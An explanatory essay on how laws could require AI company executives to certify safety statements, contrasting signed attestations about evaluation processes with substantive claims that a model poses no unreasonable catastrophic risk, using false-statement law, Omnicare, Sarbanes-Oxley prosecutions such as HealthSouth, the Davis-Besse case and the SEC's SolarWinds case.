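# Process Attestations and Substantive Safety Claims in AI Executive Certification

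## The two kinds of statement and three tests for them

In executive certification, a named officer of a company signs a formal statement and personally faces a penalty if it is false. The best-known American example is the certificate that chief executives and chief financial officers sign for their company's accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Several developers of the most capable AI models publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Lawmakers could similarly require the head of each company to certify some of this material. The law would have to specify what the certificate states, and there are two quite different options.

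> Specimen A: "We ran every evaluation our published framework requires on the released model and published all the results."

> Specimen B: "This model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm."

Specimen A is a process attestation, a signed statement about what people at the company did, while Specimen B is a substantive safety claim, a signed statement about the model itself. In the American laws and bills on the subject, "catastrophic" roughly means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" has no numerical threshold.

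### Three tests

The first test is falsifiability, which is whether obtainable evidence could show the statement to be false, and how soon. For specimen A, the evidence is in the company's files. An investigator lists the evaluations in the framework and looks for a log of each one, run on the version of the model that customers got. If a log is missing or a result was never published, the statement is false, and a disgruntled employee could prove it within a week of release.

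Specimen B is much harder to prove false. A year without disaster wouldn't confirm it, because catastrophes are rare and even a fairly dangerous model would usually go a year without causing one. A disaster wouldn't quite settle the matter either, since a small risk can be reasonable to take and still end badly. Outside testers could find some evidence sooner. If they got the model to coach an amateur through growing a pathogen, few people would still call the risk reasonable. But the signer could reply that textbooks already contain the same instructions, or that other safeguards would stop the amateur, and the argument would then be about how much risk is too much.

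Honesty requires that the signer can sincerely make the statement on the evidence held, and that the statement leaves readers with a true impression. A chief executive who has never run an evaluation can still ask for the logs, read them and sign specimen A in good conscience. But a lay reader who sees "every evaluation" will probably suppose that the evaluations cover the dangers that matter. Specimen B is harder to sign sincerely. Someone who thinks the risk is probably acceptable, but that nobody understands these models very well, can't honestly sign a flat denial, though a more confident colleague with the same evidence can. A rule that demanded specimen B would therefore select for confident signers, which may not be desirable.

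Prosecutability is whether a prosecutor or regulator could prove that the statement was false, that it mattered, and that the signer had the required state of mind. For specimen A, a missing log and an email telling the signer about it would supply most of the proof. For specimen B, the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the risk was unreasonable and that the signer knew it.

### Where the two kinds run together

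So far specimen A looks better on every count, but the two kinds of statement aren't always easy to separate. "The evaluations were adequate" sounds like a statement about process because its subject is the evaluations, but "adequate" presumably means adequate for showing that the model was safe enough to release. Anyone who wants to prove the sentence false has to argue about which dangers the model poses and whether those tests could have found them, which is an argument about specimen B.

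Specimen A can be true even if the framework is worthless. Suppose a company's framework requires only a single multiple-choice chemistry quiz. The company gives the model the quiz and publishes the score, and the chief executive signs specimen A. The statement is accurate, but nobody has learned whether the model is dangerous. Because the company wrote the framework, it decided how hard specimen A would be to satisfy, and it can rewrite the framework before the next release unless a law prevents it.

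Specimen A also involves judgement. "Requires" is only as definite as the framework's wording, and people can read the same passage differently, as they did in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. "The released model" is ambiguous if engineers kept training it after the tests. A practical way to sort clauses is to ask whether a stranger with full access to the company's records could decide if a clause is true without judging how dangerous the model is. "We ran the test on 3 March" passes, "We ran the test properly" is doubtful, and a clause that calls something "adequate" fails.

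### What a prosecutor has to prove

*18 U.S. Code § 1001* is the general US law against lying to the federal government. It applies to anyone who, in a matter within federal jurisdiction, knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document that contains one, or conceals a material fact by "any trick, scheme, or device". The statement need not be made under oath or required by another law. The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if terrorism is involved.

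The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a guide for prosecutors, divides the false-statement form of the offence into five elements, each of which the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt: the defendant made a statement or used a document; it was false or fraudulent; it was material; the defendant acted knowingly and willfully; and the matter fell within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The elements most relevant to an AI certificate are falsity, materiality and scienter (a guilty state of mind).

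Materiality is the easiest of the three tests. A falsehood is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision or was capable of doing so. The agency need not have believed the statement, or even read it. In one case the defendant argued that the sums on false tax forms were too ludicrous for any official to believe, and the appeals court answered that large sums call for attention. But the analysis starts with the decision the agency was trying to make, so if no official relies on an AI certificate to decide anything, the defence can argue that a falsehood in it was immaterial.

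Scienter is harder, partly because the courts disagree about it. Some federal appeals courts require only that the defendant spoke deliberately and knew the statement was false. Others also require that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful in some general sense, and the Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to meet that higher standard everywhere. Three regional appeals courts also require an intent to deceive, but most reject that requirement. Several courts accept "willful blindness" in place of actual knowledge, which would matter for an executive who arranged never to hear about a failed test.

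Civil cases are easier to win, partly because the usual standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court applied this standard in 2025 to a dispute over overtime pay, *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*, which OpenJurist's *604 U.S* summarises. A civil statute can also drop scienter. But a lower standard of proof mostly helps with doubtful facts, such as whether a test took place. The two sides in a case about specimen B might agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk was reasonable.

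Juries considered both kinds of statement in a nuclear case. In the fall of 2001, staff at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio wanted to delay a shutdown for a safety inspection, and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assurances about earlier inspections of the reactor vessel head, the thick steel cap on the reactor. According to a court ruling published by the Commission, the delayed inspection revealed a football-sized cavity that boric acid had eaten into the head.

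A jury convicted one employee, David Geisen, in part over claims about process. According to the Department of Justice, the documents included statements that engineers had been able to inspect areas that nobody could inspect, and that they had completed corrosion-control procedures when they had not. The judge sentenced Geisen to four months of home confinement and three years of probation (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008). The same jury acquitted a co-defendant, Rodney Cook, of similar charges.

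Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the plant, had made a claim much closer to "the evaluations were adequate". The Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) reports that Siemaszko falsely represented past inspections as "adequate to assure safe operation". A second jury convicted Siemaszko too. Claims Journal (2008) reported guilty verdicts on three of five counts, including concealment of material information, and acquittal on two counts of making false statements. It's hard to tell from those verdicts whether the word "adequate" alone would have led to a conviction. The case does show that a judgement about safety can be at issue in a criminal trial when the speaker has withheld facts that bear on it.

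### False and misleading

Siemaszko's split verdict points to a distinction between deception and false statements that matters a great deal for specimen A. A person can deceive without saying anything untrue, and whether that is a crime depends on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *Thompson v. United States* (2025).

Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had taken three loans totaling $219,000 from a local bank. After the bank failed, a company collecting for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) billed him for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson disputed the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000. That was the amount of the first loan, so his statement was true but left out the other two loans. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014 of title 18, which forbids "any false statement" meant to influence the FDIC. A jury convicted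 him, and he served four months in prison. Howe recounts the case in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges*.

All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had read the statute too broadly. They reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, and a true statement is not false. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Review* (2025) adds that Congress put the word "misleading" in other statutes but left it out of section 1014, presumably on purpose. The justices didn't clear Thompson but sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether a reasonable jury could find the statements actually false. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that at least some context bears on that question. A case note from the University of Alabama's law school, *Thompson v. United States* (2026), supports the result but raises the concern that judges will now analyze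 sentences in isolation. It favors Justice Alito's emphasis, in his concurrence, on how people understand a remark in ordinary conversation.

Suppose that a company runs every evaluation in its framework and publishes every result. Its researchers also run a test that the framework doesn't mention, and find that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. The chief executive knows this and signs specimen A. The certificate is true but badly misleading. The defence would first cite *Thompson* if the statute forbade only false statements, but a prosecutor would have an arguable case if it forbade "false or misleading" ones. Even under the narrower statute, a jury might well find specimen A false if the company had given it in reply to a regulator who asked whether it held any worrying test results.

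*Thompson* concerns section 1014. Unlike section 1014, section 1001 has a materiality requirement and extends to "fraudulent" statements and concealment. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Misleading But Not False* (2025) suggests that *Thompson* could affect prosecutions across federal law, though how far is uncertain. Courts had already allowed literal truth as a defence under section 1001, though they construe it narrowly. The Department of Justice also points prosecutors to a footnote in a 1973 perjury case, *Bronston v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished perjury from criminal fraud. A witness only answers questions, whereas a fraudster generally selects and arranges the true statements that create the false impression. In that comparison, an executive who drafts the certificate looks more like the fraudster than one who signs wording fixed by statute.

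The concealment clause may not cover the power-grid example. A prosecutor who relies on it must show that a statute, regulation or government form gave the defendant a legal duty to disclose the fact. If the law requires only specimen A, the defendant may have no duty to mention a test outside the framework.

### When "we believe" is false

Any competent lawyer advising the signer of specimen B would want it to read "We believe this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." Adding "We believe" makes it a statement of opinion, and an opinion can turn out to be wrong without counting as a false statement. The leading authority on when an opinion is false or misleading is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

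Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it offered shares to the public, it stated in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep the document from being misleading.

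Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court illustrated the difference with the example of a TV manufacturer's chief executive. "Our TVs have the highest resolution on the market" is false if a rival released a higher-resolution TV last month, even if the executive doesn't know about it. "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution" is still true then, because the executive does believe it. A statement of opinion can still be false or misleading in three ways.

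The speaker may not hold the stated opinion. Every opinion statement asserts one fact, that the speaker believes it. An executive who claims to believe that the company's sets rank first, while knowing that they came second, has misstated that fact. For specimen B, the evidence would be a private message in which the signer calls the model too dangerous to release.

A statement of opinion may also contain a false claim of fact. In the Court's example, a company says it believes its product has the best resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack, when the company has no such technology. An AI company would do the same if it said it believed its model was safe because the model had failed every bioweapons test, when the model had passed one.

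An opinion can also mislead a reasonable reader if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence is misleading even if the company sincerely believes it. Similarly, a reader of "we believe this model poses no unreasonable risk" would expect that somebody had looked into the risk and that the company's own safety staff hadn't concluded otherwise. This rule is the most useful part of *Omnicare* for AI certification because it ties a substantive claim to process. A challenger can attack the belief by showing what the company did or didn't do, without first proving how dangerous the model is.

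The Court put limits on this. An opinion doesn't mislead merely because the speaker knew of something on the other side. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may keep quiet about the doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. The same would presumably apply to one worried researcher on a safety team. Readers must also take the document's hedges and disclaimers into account. A more precise opinion implies more checking, so stating a belief that the warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions implies more checking than stating a belief that it holds enough to meet demand. By that logic, a certificate that put a figure on the risk would imply more work than specimen B does.

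The points about disbelief and embedded facts carry over well outside securities law. They concern what an opinion asserts, the Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation for them, and Justice Scalia accepted them although he disagreed with much of the rest. However, the Court added that a speaker who privately disbelieves an opinion is not liable under section 11 if the opinion turns out to be correct. An executive who signed "we believe" while thinking the model dangerous could answer that no one has shown the risk to be unreasonable, which is the same difficulty that arose with specimen B.

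The rule about omitted facts is harder to apply to other laws because it rests on section 11's wording about omissions. Section 11 is a civil provision with strict liability, so the buyer need not prove any intent to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court also found support for the rule in the common law, especially where the speaker has special knowledge that the listener can't get, which describes an AI developer fairly well. Scalia objected that the common law made speakers liable only if they meant to deceive, and that someone who relies on an expert accepts the expert's own view of how much investigation is enough. That objection failed for a civil claim under section 11, but something close to it would probably succeed in a prosecution under section 1001, because the government has to prove what the signer knew. The prosecutor would need to show not only that the company's testing was objectively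 thin, but that the executive knew it was thin and knew that the certificate implied otherwise.

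## The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate

American executives have been signing both kinds of statement in a single document since 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Two of its sections require the chief executive and the chief financial officer to vouch for the quarterly and annual reports their company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 302 sets out a long certificate, which the SEC enforces through civil cases. Section 906 sets out a shorter one and makes it a crime to sign it knowing that the report is wrong. Officers already had to sign reports before the act, but no statute required them to certify anything about the contents, according to the Justice Department's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002).

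### What the officers certify

Section 302 appears in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (Commerce and Trade), and section 906 appears in Title 18 (Crimes and Criminal Procedure). Much of the longer certificate concerns internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment.

| Clause | What the officers certify | Kind | Limited to the officer's knowledge? |
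|---|---|---|---|
| 302, clause 1 | They have reviewed the report | Process | No |
| 302, clause 2 | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | Substance | Yes |
| 302, clause 3 | The accounts "fairly present" the company's condition and results in all material respects | Substance | Yes |
| 302, clause 4 | They are responsible for the controls, designed them so that important information reaches them, evaluated them within the past 90 days and reported their conclusions | Mostly process | No |
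| 302, clause 5 | They told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls | Process | No |
| 302, clause 6 | The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | Process | No |
| 906 | The report "fully complies" with the reporting law and "fairly presents" the company's condition and results | Substance | No, but the crime requires knowledge |

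Section 302 limits only the substantive clauses to what the officer knows. This is reasonable because officers know whether they read the report, but no chief executive can check every invoice. The qualifier lets an honest officer sign despite that limit, much as "we believe" did for the opinions in *Omnicare*. It also lets a dishonest officer plead ignorance, although clause 4 weakens that excuse because the officer has also certified designing controls to make sure that subordinates passed on the important facts. The plea may still be true, since subordinates can get around good controls.

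Clause 4 is mostly about process, but the officers must also give their conclusions about the "effectiveness" of the controls, and "effective" raises the same difficulty as "adequate".

Under Section 906, the officer certifies without qualification that the report is fair, and the penalty applies only if the officer knew otherwise. A law could treat specimen B the same way. That would protect honest signers who turned out to be wrong, but it wouldn't help someone who is unsure.

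A finance chief who is unsure about a report can delay it instead of signing. The defence lawyers Salky and Rosman (2004) pointed out in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* that an officer who knows a report is unfair can hold it back until it is fair. At the time, the securities laws fined the company only $100 a day for the delay, though investors might punish it more severely. An AI company would probably lose far more by holding back a finished model, so its chief executive would be under greater pressure to sign.

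### Penalties and prosecutions

Section 906 creates two grades of offence. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums are 20 years and $5 million. The difference is hard to see at first, since officers rarely sign certificates unintentionally. The government's explanation, which Salky and Rosman thought was probably right, was that the lesser offence requires only that the officer knew the report was wrong, while the greater one also requires that the officer knew signing it was illegal.

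These penalties added less to the law than they might seem to. Knowingly and wilfully filing a false report with the SEC was already a crime, and the same Act doubled the maximum sentence to 20 years. The Act also created a securities-fraud offence, section 1348, with a maximum of 25 years. A prosecutor who can prove a wilful false certification can therefore usually bring other charges that are at least as serious.

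A complete count of section 906 cases is hard to find, but the partial counts are small. In 2007 the Justice Department announced that its corporate fraud task force had obtained 1,236 convictions in five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers. According to the magazine CFO, only three finance chiefs' convictions rested on direct violations of Sarbanes-Oxley, whereas section 1348 was involved in more than 50 cases. The task force's list left out some famous defendants, so the true figure may be a little higher. Section 1348 is still used regularly. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1348*, a page of federal court statistics, shows 25 prosecutions and 11 convictions in fiscal year 2026 up to June.

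Two finance chiefs at the hospital company HealthSouth, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to certification offences, along with other crimes, in March 2003. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), a law firm's post based on a Wall Street Journal article, therefore overstates its case in claiming that the threat of jail went unused in the Act's first ten years. But the post gives a plausible reason for prosecutors' caution. David Cardona, a former FBI official, told the Journal that the acquittal of two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009 had made the government doubt that it could persuade juries in technical financial cases.

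### HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy and four others founded HealthSouth, which had about 1,800 locations by 2002. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleged that he and his senior officers added about $2.7 billion in fictitious income to the company's books between 1996 and 2003. Internal reports often showed profits below Wall Street's expectations. According to the indictment, Scrushy then had senior officers inflate the figures, and some staff called the false entries "filling the hole".

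Healthcare companies bill insurers for more than they expect to collect and subtract an estimate of the difference, so the staff could create income by changing that estimate. The staff then had to invent matching assets, such as equipment and cash, to make the books balance. Scrushy's compensation from 1996 to 2002 was about $267 million, mostly in stock options.

Prosecutors brought three charges against Scrushy under section 906, all for the more serious, wilful offence. One concerned the report for the second quarter of 2002, which he had certified himself. He briefly stepped down as chief executive later that year, and another charge alleged that he caused his successor and the finance chief to certify a false third-quarter report. The third alleged that he tried in March 2003 to get the finance chief to certify an amended version. The Department of Justice announced that Scrushy had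 signed the false third-quarter report too.

Scrushy's lawyers asked the court to strike out the certification charges because "fairly presents" and "willfully certifies" were too vague. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama refused in November 2004, in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*. She reasoned that auditors had long applied the phrase "fairly presents" and that Congress had used similar words in pension and investment law. But she also adopted the government's own demanding account of what it had to prove, which was that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, certified it anyway, knew that the law forbade this, and specifically intended to break the law.

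Testimony began in January 2005. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's former finance chiefs: Owens, Smith, Aaron Beam, Michael Martin and Malcolm McVay. All five testified that Scrushy was involved, and most said they had felt unable to report the fraud or even to leave the company, according to CFO. Jurors also heard 40 minutes of conversation that Owens had secretly recorded, in which Scrushy spoke of the ties that held the HealthSouth "family" together. Scrushy did not testify, and the defence argued that he had signed the filings on the advice of subordinates and knew nothing of the fraud.

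The jury began deliberating on 19 May and at one point told the judge that it was deadlocked. According to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005), it started again on 22 June after an alternate replaced a sick juror. Six days later it acquitted Scrushy of all 36 remaining charges. Fox News' *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts* quotes one juror's explanation: "The fraud was there. The smoking gun wasn't." Jurors also said they didn't believe the finance chiefs, according to a radio transcript on the website Tingroom. Judge Blackburn clearly did believe them, because when she sentenced Owens she told him that the fraud's real instigator had "escaped justice", according to a press report reproduced by the University of Wollongong.

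A single acquittal isn't strong evidence about the statute. Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist with a Christian television programme, and the jury came from his home town. The verdict form was 37 pages long. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, the lawyer Timothy Hoeffner called false certification just another variation on the basic fraud charge. A jury convinced that Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have convicted him of false certification too.

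The case does show how little the signature helped to prove knowledge. Scrushy had clearly certified the second-quarter report, and the jurors accepted that there had been a fraud, but they doubted that he had known about it. The evidence that he had came largely from people who had admitted to lying and were waiting to be sentenced. Prosecutors of an AI executive could easily face the same problem. Suppose specimen A is false because somebody at the company faked a test log. The head of evaluations pleads guilty and testifies that the chief executive knew. The chief executive replies, as Scrushy's lawyers did, that a busy signer has to trust the staff.

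A better certificate could supply some of the missing evidence. It could include the evaluation results, with the signer's initials on each page, and a line certifying that the signer had asked the head of evaluations in person about failed or missing tests. These additions wouldn't expose a well-faked log, but a chief executive who had initialled a page of bad results couldn't later claim never to have seen them.

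### Civil cases

Civil cases don't always require proof of knowledge. Shareholders and the SEC were still suing Scrushy when Vogt (2005) reported on the acquittal. In 2009 an Alabama judge, sitting without a jury, held him responsible for the fraud in a shareholders' suit and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Under Section 304 of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made selling company shares in the 12 months after the faulty report. The text doesn't require the misconduct to be theirs.

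The SEC can also sue over the section 302 certificate itself. In *SEC v. Cedric Kushner Promotions*, described in *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), the SEC alleged that the chief executive had signed the annual report and the certificate without reading either. If so, clause 1, which states that the officer has reviewed the report, was false even if the accounts were accurate, and the SEC didn't need to show that the executive knew of any error in them. However, the complaint also alleged other fraud, and a lawyer who read it thought the SEC would probably have sued even without the certificate.

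That was typical. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a study by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg of two decades of enforcement. The SEC's rule under section 302 covers negligence as well as intent, which should make it easy to use. Yet from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions under the rule against chief executives and finance chiefs, whereas it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and apparently only one solely over a knowing one. It nearly always added the certification claim to a fraud claim. The defendants mostly ran small companies, and the abstract of the full article (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025, in *Unflexed Muscle*) describes enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

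The authors blame the SEC's policy more than the law, and the numbers support this view, since the negligence standard was available all along. An early law-review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, had argued instead for changing the criminal law to also punish officers who certified recklessly. That change might have helped against an executive who signs without reading, but it would probably have made little difference in Scrushy's trial, where prosecutors argued that he had directed the fraud.

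### Why "fairly presents" can be tested

"Fairly presents" had a settled use before Congress put it in a criminal statute, though it sounds almost as vague as "no unreasonable risk". American accountants and regulators have been developing a common set of rules, now known as generally accepted accounting principles, since the 1930s. Two accountants who disagree about when to record a sale can look up the answer, or at least narrow the disagreement. Salky and Rosman noted that the SEC reads "fairly presents" as broader than the accounting rules, so accounts could follow every rule and still be unfair. But they added that executives already used similar words in their letters to auditors and could be expected to understand them.

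An outside auditor also checks the accounts against those rules before the officers' certificate reaches investors. If the accounts are wrong, the company may have to publish a restatement, which corrects figures it has already issued. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a House subcommittee that public companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, down from a peak of 1,788 in 2006 but more than 25% above the figure for 2020. Although a restatement doesn't show that anybody lied, it usually settles whether the old figures were right, and a prosecutor can then concentrate on who knew they were wrong.

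Specimen B has nothing comparable to the accounting rules. Without agreed rules on how much risk is reasonable, outside testers can't judge the company's claim to be fair in the way an auditor can. A correction is also harder to imagine. Last year's income is a fact about the past, and a company can recalculate it after finding missing invoices. It could also withdraw a risk estimate after discovering a new capability, and a law could require it to publish the correction, but the new estimate would be another judgement about events that may never happen.

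The process part of Sarbanes-Oxley has critics too, so its record may not support limiting an AI certificate to process. Section 404 requires managers to report on their internal controls each year, and at many larger companies an outside auditor must also report on them. In testimony, Cunningham cited a Center for Audit Quality study of restatements between 2013 and 2022. Only 8 to 26% of the control reports that came before a material restatement identified the relevant problem, while 50 to 60% identified it only afterwards. Cunningham's explanation was that companies have come to design controls that are easy to audit, whether or not they work well.

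Those figures probably understate the value of the reports. If a company found a weakness early and fixed it, it may have avoided a restatement, and that success wouldn't appear in the study. Still, it's fairly damning that most of the reports missed the problem that mattered. Reports on AI evaluations could miss more, because auditors know from long experience how people falsify accounts, while nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could be dangerous.

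### Copying the certificate for AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes to copy the Act's personal certification, independent audits, oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies, like public companies before 2002, know far more than outsiders, have reasons to exaggerate, and report on themselves without an outside check. The proposal would also make companies disclose features that make a model seem human, and would stop them from shifting responsibility onto the AI as a legal person.

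The preprint objects that AI companies make capability claims, publish safety evaluations and declare models ready for deployment without their officers being personally liable for misrepresentation. If officers had to certify all three, they would be signing different kinds of statements. "The model scored 62% on this test" is easy to check, and a statement that the company ran and published its evaluations is a process attestation. "This model is ready for deployment" is much closer to a substantive safety claim, though it sounds more modest.

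Most of section 302 could carry over with little rewriting. The chief executive would certify that they had read the safety report and that, to their knowledge, it contained no material falsehood or misleading omission. The officers would also certify that they had set up and recently checked a system for bringing dangerous findings to their attention, and had told the board and the outside evaluators about its serious weaknesses. The clause on omissions would improve on specimen A, because the chief executive in the power-grid example could hardly sign it if the safety report left out the test. Clause 3 wouldn't carry over. An officer could sign a statement that the report "fairly presents the model's risk", but no shared rules would define that phrase.

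The original certificate's history also suggests some objections. If the SEC rarely uses a negligence rule that it has had for over 20 years, a new AI regulator might not use one either, and a certificate that nobody enforces could reassure the public more than it should. Cunningham gave recent averages of $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year for Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, and smaller companies bear a disproportionate share of the burden. The money would be trivial for the largest AI developers, though not for a start-up, but the hours could matter even at a large company. According to Cunningham, practitioners report that auditors who had to document every control sometimes spent less time on the difficult accounting judgements that often lead to restatements. Safety researchers could similarly end up documenting required tests instead of looking for dangers that the framework doesn't mention.

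## Cybersecurity attestations in the courts

Cybersecurity is a closer match for AI safety than accounting is, because nobody can prove that a computer system is secure. A tester may miss a hole, and next year's attackers may use a method that nobody has thought of yet. Companies still have to tell customers, investors and governments something about their security, and they often describe their precautions, such as password rules. Some of those descriptions have led to lawsuits and, in one recent case, an indictment.

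### SolarWinds' security statement

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 hackers, widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into an Orion update, which potentially gave them access to thousands of SolarWinds' customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer (CISO), Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. It was the agency's first cybersecurity case against an individual CISO, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski et al., 2025).

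Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. It described the company's password rules, limits on who could use which systems, methods for writing secure software, and use of the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). American Banker's *SEC settles with SolarWinds and its CISO over 2020 breach* reports that, although the statement wasn't a certificate, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC pursue Brown personally because he considered him "primarily responsible for creating and approving" it.

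In July 2024 Engelmayer ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss the case and let the SEC proceed with its claims about access controls and passwords. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The Security Statement had said that SolarWinds gave authorized users unique account IDs, and that its password policy covered "all applicable information systems, applications, and databases". The SEC alleged that the company didn't enforce strong passwords everywhere. In November 2019 an outside researcher had found that the password for a public server that distributed the company's software updates was "solarwinds123". Engelmayer held that, if the SEC's account was right, the descriptions of passwords and access controls were misleading "by a wide margin".

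The judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements "non-actionable corporate puffery", meaning sales talk too general to mislead a reasonable investor. "We take security very seriously" would probably be an example. Much of what AI companies publish about their commitment to safety is similarly vague, and a court might well treat it the same way.

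The SEC also lost its claims about SolarWinds' warnings to investors. The company had warned that its systems were vulnerable to attack by foreign states, and the SEC objected that this was boilerplate that left out specific, known problems. It's very hard to prove such a warning false, since every system is vulnerable to some extent. An AI company's statement that "our models may pose serious risks" is similarly hard to prove false.

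The sources disagree about whether the SEC's claim over SolarWinds's statement that it followed the NIST framework survived dismissal. Tannenbaum and colleagues write that only the claims about passwords and access controls survived. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) describes the surviving claims more broadly, as those about the Security Statement. The second account is probably right, because the two sides were still exchanging facts about the framework in 2025. But Engelmayer was already sceptical of the SEC's NIST claim in 2024.

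SolarWinds pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* that the framework has no minimum score. It's a tool for finding weaknesses and planning improvements, so a company can follow it and still score badly. SolarWinds added that much of the SEC's evidence came from a preliminary self-assessment against a different set of standards. Whatever the merits of that reply, "we follow the framework" is a weak statement if the framework doesn't require any particular result. Specimen A has the same weakness when an AI company's framework is undemanding or ambiguous.

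### How many exceptions make a statement false?

Even the password claim was hard to settle. A password policy can cover all applicable systems even if one server's administrator ignored it, and most readers would expect a large company to have a few lapses. The SEC therefore needed to show a pattern, not just one server with a terrible password. Its *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that SolarWinds "systemically failed" to follow many of its stated practices, and quoted a 2020 email that warned Brown of a "systemic issue" with awareness of security requirements.

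The evidence that emerged before trial was more favourable to SolarWinds. In a joint statement of facts, the SEC accepted that the company had used the NIST framework, given staff access according to their roles, enforced password complexity and tested its software for vulnerabilities. In April 2025, SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the SEC now admitted the company had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies" (MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025)). The SEC answered in June that a jury should decide whether to believe the defence's explanations, including a defendant's claim that his own incriminating words were "hyperbole" (MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025)).

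Engelmayer never ruled on that request. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025 but didn't complete it, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the whole case "with prejudice", so it can't sue again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants gave up any claims against the agency over the litigation. The agency's only stated reason was "the exercise of its discretion", which it repeated in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

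Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute the dismissal to the new administration's narrower enforcement priorities. In an interview with Todd (2025) in *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, Serrin Turner, one of SolarWinds' lawyers, attributes it to the SEC's admissions about the facts. Both explanations could be right. No court decided whether the Security Statement was true, so the 2024 ruling is mainly useful for showing which kinds of sentences a plaintiff can sue over.

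SolarWinds had made definite statements about passwords and access, so the parties could check them against the company's records, which largely supported them. The court dismissed the claims over the company's vaguer podcast statements without needing to examine any records. The SEC's defeat is not a good argument against specific statements, because a falsifiable statement that is mostly true should hold up when it is checked.

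The case does suggest being careful with general descriptions. "We follow our safety framework" leaves room to argue about how many lapses are too many, whereas specimen A's "every evaluation" is false if the company skipped one. A signer who knows about a skipped test can change the sentence to say so. The stricter wording is harder for the company to satisfy, but it's easier to judge and, with the exceptions listed, easier to sign honestly.

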